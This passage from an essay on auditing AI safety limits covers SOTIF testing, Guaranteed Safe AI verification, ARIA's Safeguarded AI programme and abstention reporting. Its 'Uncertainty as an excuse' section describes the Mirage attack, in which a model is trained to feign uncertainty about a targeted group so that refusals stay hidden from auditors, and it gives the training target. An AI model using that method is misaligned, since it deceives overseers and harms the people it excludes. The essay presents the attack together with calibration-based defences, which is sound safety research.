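Car-safety engineers already keep separate evidence for known and unknown dangers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, is the full standard that grew out of the 2019 specification with its four categories of driving scenario. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and each includes its own evaluation of the remaining risk. Engineers can't design a specific test for a danger that nobody has thought of. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, but use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

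Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine the standard's example of how much testing this takes. It starts from a tolerable rate of harm and works back to R, the tolerable rate of a dangerous behaviour. If such behaviour occurs at random, the amount of testing needed is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R},$$

where α is the required confidence. Suppose the delivery company will tolerate one injury per million hours from sudden swerves, and one swerve in 100 injures somebody. It can then tolerate one swerve every 10,000 hours. To be 95% confident of meeting that rate, it needs about 30,000 hours of driving without a swerve.

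Putze and colleagues object that a single harm usually has several possible causes, which the example leaves out. In their illustration, a truck with plates of ice on its roof drives ahead of an automated car. The car may follow too closely because its sensors can barely observe the truck's load. It may also swerve badly when the ice falls, because its designers specified a poor manoeuvre. Either way, the ice can hit the car and injure the passengers. They propose adding up the probabilities of every known chain of events that leads to the injury. The approach also suits accident investigation, because the chains need different repairs. Better sensors would help the car keep its distance but would not improve the manoeuvre.

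A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in the standard. But Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", a term many of its other definitions depend on. They also found that the clauses they examined allow companies to assess every risk in words, without numbers. Two companies could therefore classify the same incident differently and both claim to follow the standard.

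The standard sorts scenarios by what engineers know, whereas an uncertainty limit depends on what the model has learned. Engineers may list "robot meets a horse" as a known hazard even though the robot's training data contain no horses. An investigator would need to check both the list and the training data, because adding horses to the list does not change the robot's model.

### A world model and a safety specification

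*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division for AI systems in general. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the delivery robot, the world model would predict how pedestrians move, and the specification would contain the limit on forcing them off the pavement.

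Separating the model, the specification and the verifier gives an investigator three places to look after an accident. The model may have predicted wrongly, the specification may have allowed something people object to, or the verifier may have approved a faulty proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers must represent epistemic uncertainty about the model and the conditions in which the model applies, and that people should be able to audit or monitor it while the system runs. If observations contradict the model, a backup system can take over, which amounts to an uncertainty limit outside the specification.

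The final guarantee can still combine uncertainty and known harm into one figure. In an example from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, people should believe it will do so in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ε at 0.001 and 50 steps, that is about 95%. A system with a perfect model and a rule that permits harm on 5% of runs would have the same figure, so an auditor needs the separate figures for uncertainty and known harm as well as the combined one.

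Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the design makes democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can discuss a written specification and challenge its assumptions. They also acknowledge that such a specification is hard to write. "Harm" is a vague term with disputed cases, and a measurable substitute may stop matching real harm once a system optimises for it. The specification also isn't fully independent of the model, because it is written in the model's terms. If the model cannot represent the edge of a pavement, no rule about pushing people off it can work.

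Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work because general models were improving so quickly, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It decided to broaden the programme's software tools to cover "mathematical assurance and auditability" in more fields.

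The programme's revised plan appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann expects AI agents to produce more proofs than people could ever check line by line. Software can check the proofs, but people still have to audit the specifications and assumptions that the proofs depend on. The programme is funding tools that expose hidden assumptions and tools that check, while a system runs, whether observations fit the mathematical model. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

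If proofs become easy to produce, as Ammann expects, keeping the specification separate from the model becomes more valuable, because different people are able to judge each one. Residents can say whether a 5% rate of displaced pedestrians is acceptable, but few could judge whether the model predicts pedestrians well.

### What direct evidence would look like

These works support parts of the claim about audits but don't test it. Dalrymple and colleagues make an argument, ISO 21448 sets out a procedure, and Eilers and colleagues measure how well a monitor catches hazards. None of them compares the diagnoses of investigators given separate numbers with those of investigators given a merged score, and neither do Seo and colleagues' experiments with learned filters. On this evidence, the claim that separate limits speed up diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

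A good experiment would include a third group whose robot uses one merged limit but logs both numbers. If that group did as well as the one with separate limits, the benefit would come from recording both numbers, and companies could get it without changing how their robots decide. The experiment should also vary the quality of the trip records, because with thousands of similar trips on file, investigators may find most causes from either log.

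Audits of whole systems have the same problem as audits of single decisions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that current leaderboards don't distinguish a language model with an accuracy of 0.85 and 5% abstention from one with the same accuracy and 40% abstention, although the two behave differently. Out of 100 questions, the first answers 95 and gets about 81 right, while the second answers 60 and gets 51 right. The paper recommends reporting abstention rates beside accuracy. Its scoring rule covers abstention for lack of ability but not refusals under a safety policy, so that those refusals aren't mistaken for ignorance.

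### Uncertainty as an excuse

A separate category for uncertainty also gives companies a new way to mislead auditors. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender's model labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review that many will abandon.

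Their attack, called Mirage, trains a model to be unsure about chosen cases while still giving the right answer. For these cases, the training target gives the correct answer a probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where C is the number of possible answers and ε sets how strongly the target favours the correct one. The other answers share the rest equally. With two possible answers and ε = 0.2, the correct one gets 60%. If the lender sends every case below 80% confidence to review, all the targeted applicants end up there. An audit that checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong, because the model still favours the correct answer.

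The delivery company could do the same to an estate where deliveries earn little. Its robots would stop at the boundary and record that the area was unfamiliar. After an accident on the market street, the company might also prefer to blame unfamiliar conditions, since ignorance sounds more forgivable than a known rate of 12%. The company couldn't use that excuse with a merged score, but the public also wouldn't learn the reason for a refusal.

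Rabanser and colleagues guard against exaggerated uncertainty by checking calibration, which means comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. If the model is 60% confident about a group of cases but gets 95% of them right, its uncertainty is exaggerated. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor verify that the confidence figures come from the model in use without seeing the model's parameters.

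The auditor's reference data must include the cases in question, and an average over all cases can hide the problem. If the targeted group makes up 2% of the data and the model is otherwise well calibrated, a gap of 35 percentage points adds only 0.7 points to the average error. Poor calibration can also be accidental, so a failed check shows that the stated uncertainty is wrong but not that anyone intended it. For the delivery robot, a simpler check against trip records would catch the crudest cases. A company with 2,500 recorded trips down the market street would struggle to explain why the street is marked as unfamiliar in its log.

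An honest company has extra work too, because it must justify two thresholds. To defend an uncertainty limit of 0.10, it would have to show how many hazards the robot misses and how many needless stops it makes at that setting, as Eilers and colleagues did for their monitor. It would have to repeat those tests whenever it changed the models.

### Why a low uncertainty reading proves little

The most serious risk is that an investigator will trust the uncertainty reading too much. A robot with an uncertainty limit doesn't go ahead when U is above the limit. If the limit works as designed, every accident log will therefore contain a low U, even when the accident happened in an unfamiliar place that the measure failed to recognise.

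Suppose a fleet of robots makes 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them in unfamiliar situations. The uncertainty measure catches 90% of those, and the robots go ahead in the other 500. If the chance of an accident is one in 1,000 in familiar situations and one in five in unfamiliar ones, the fleet will have about 95 accidents in familiar situations and 100 in unfamiliar ones. More than half the accidents happen in situations the measure missed, even though it is fairly good. The logged uncertainty is low for all 195, so an investigator who trusted the logs would blame every accident on the harm model or bad luck.

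The investigator therefore needs a second measure of familiarity that plays no part in the robot's decisions. One option is the number of similar trips, which distinguished the causes in the station passage. But somebody has to decide which trips count as similar. If the robot slips on an icy footbridge in January and the records contain 10,000 crossings, all made in summer, the trip will look familiar or unfamiliar depending on whether those crossings count.
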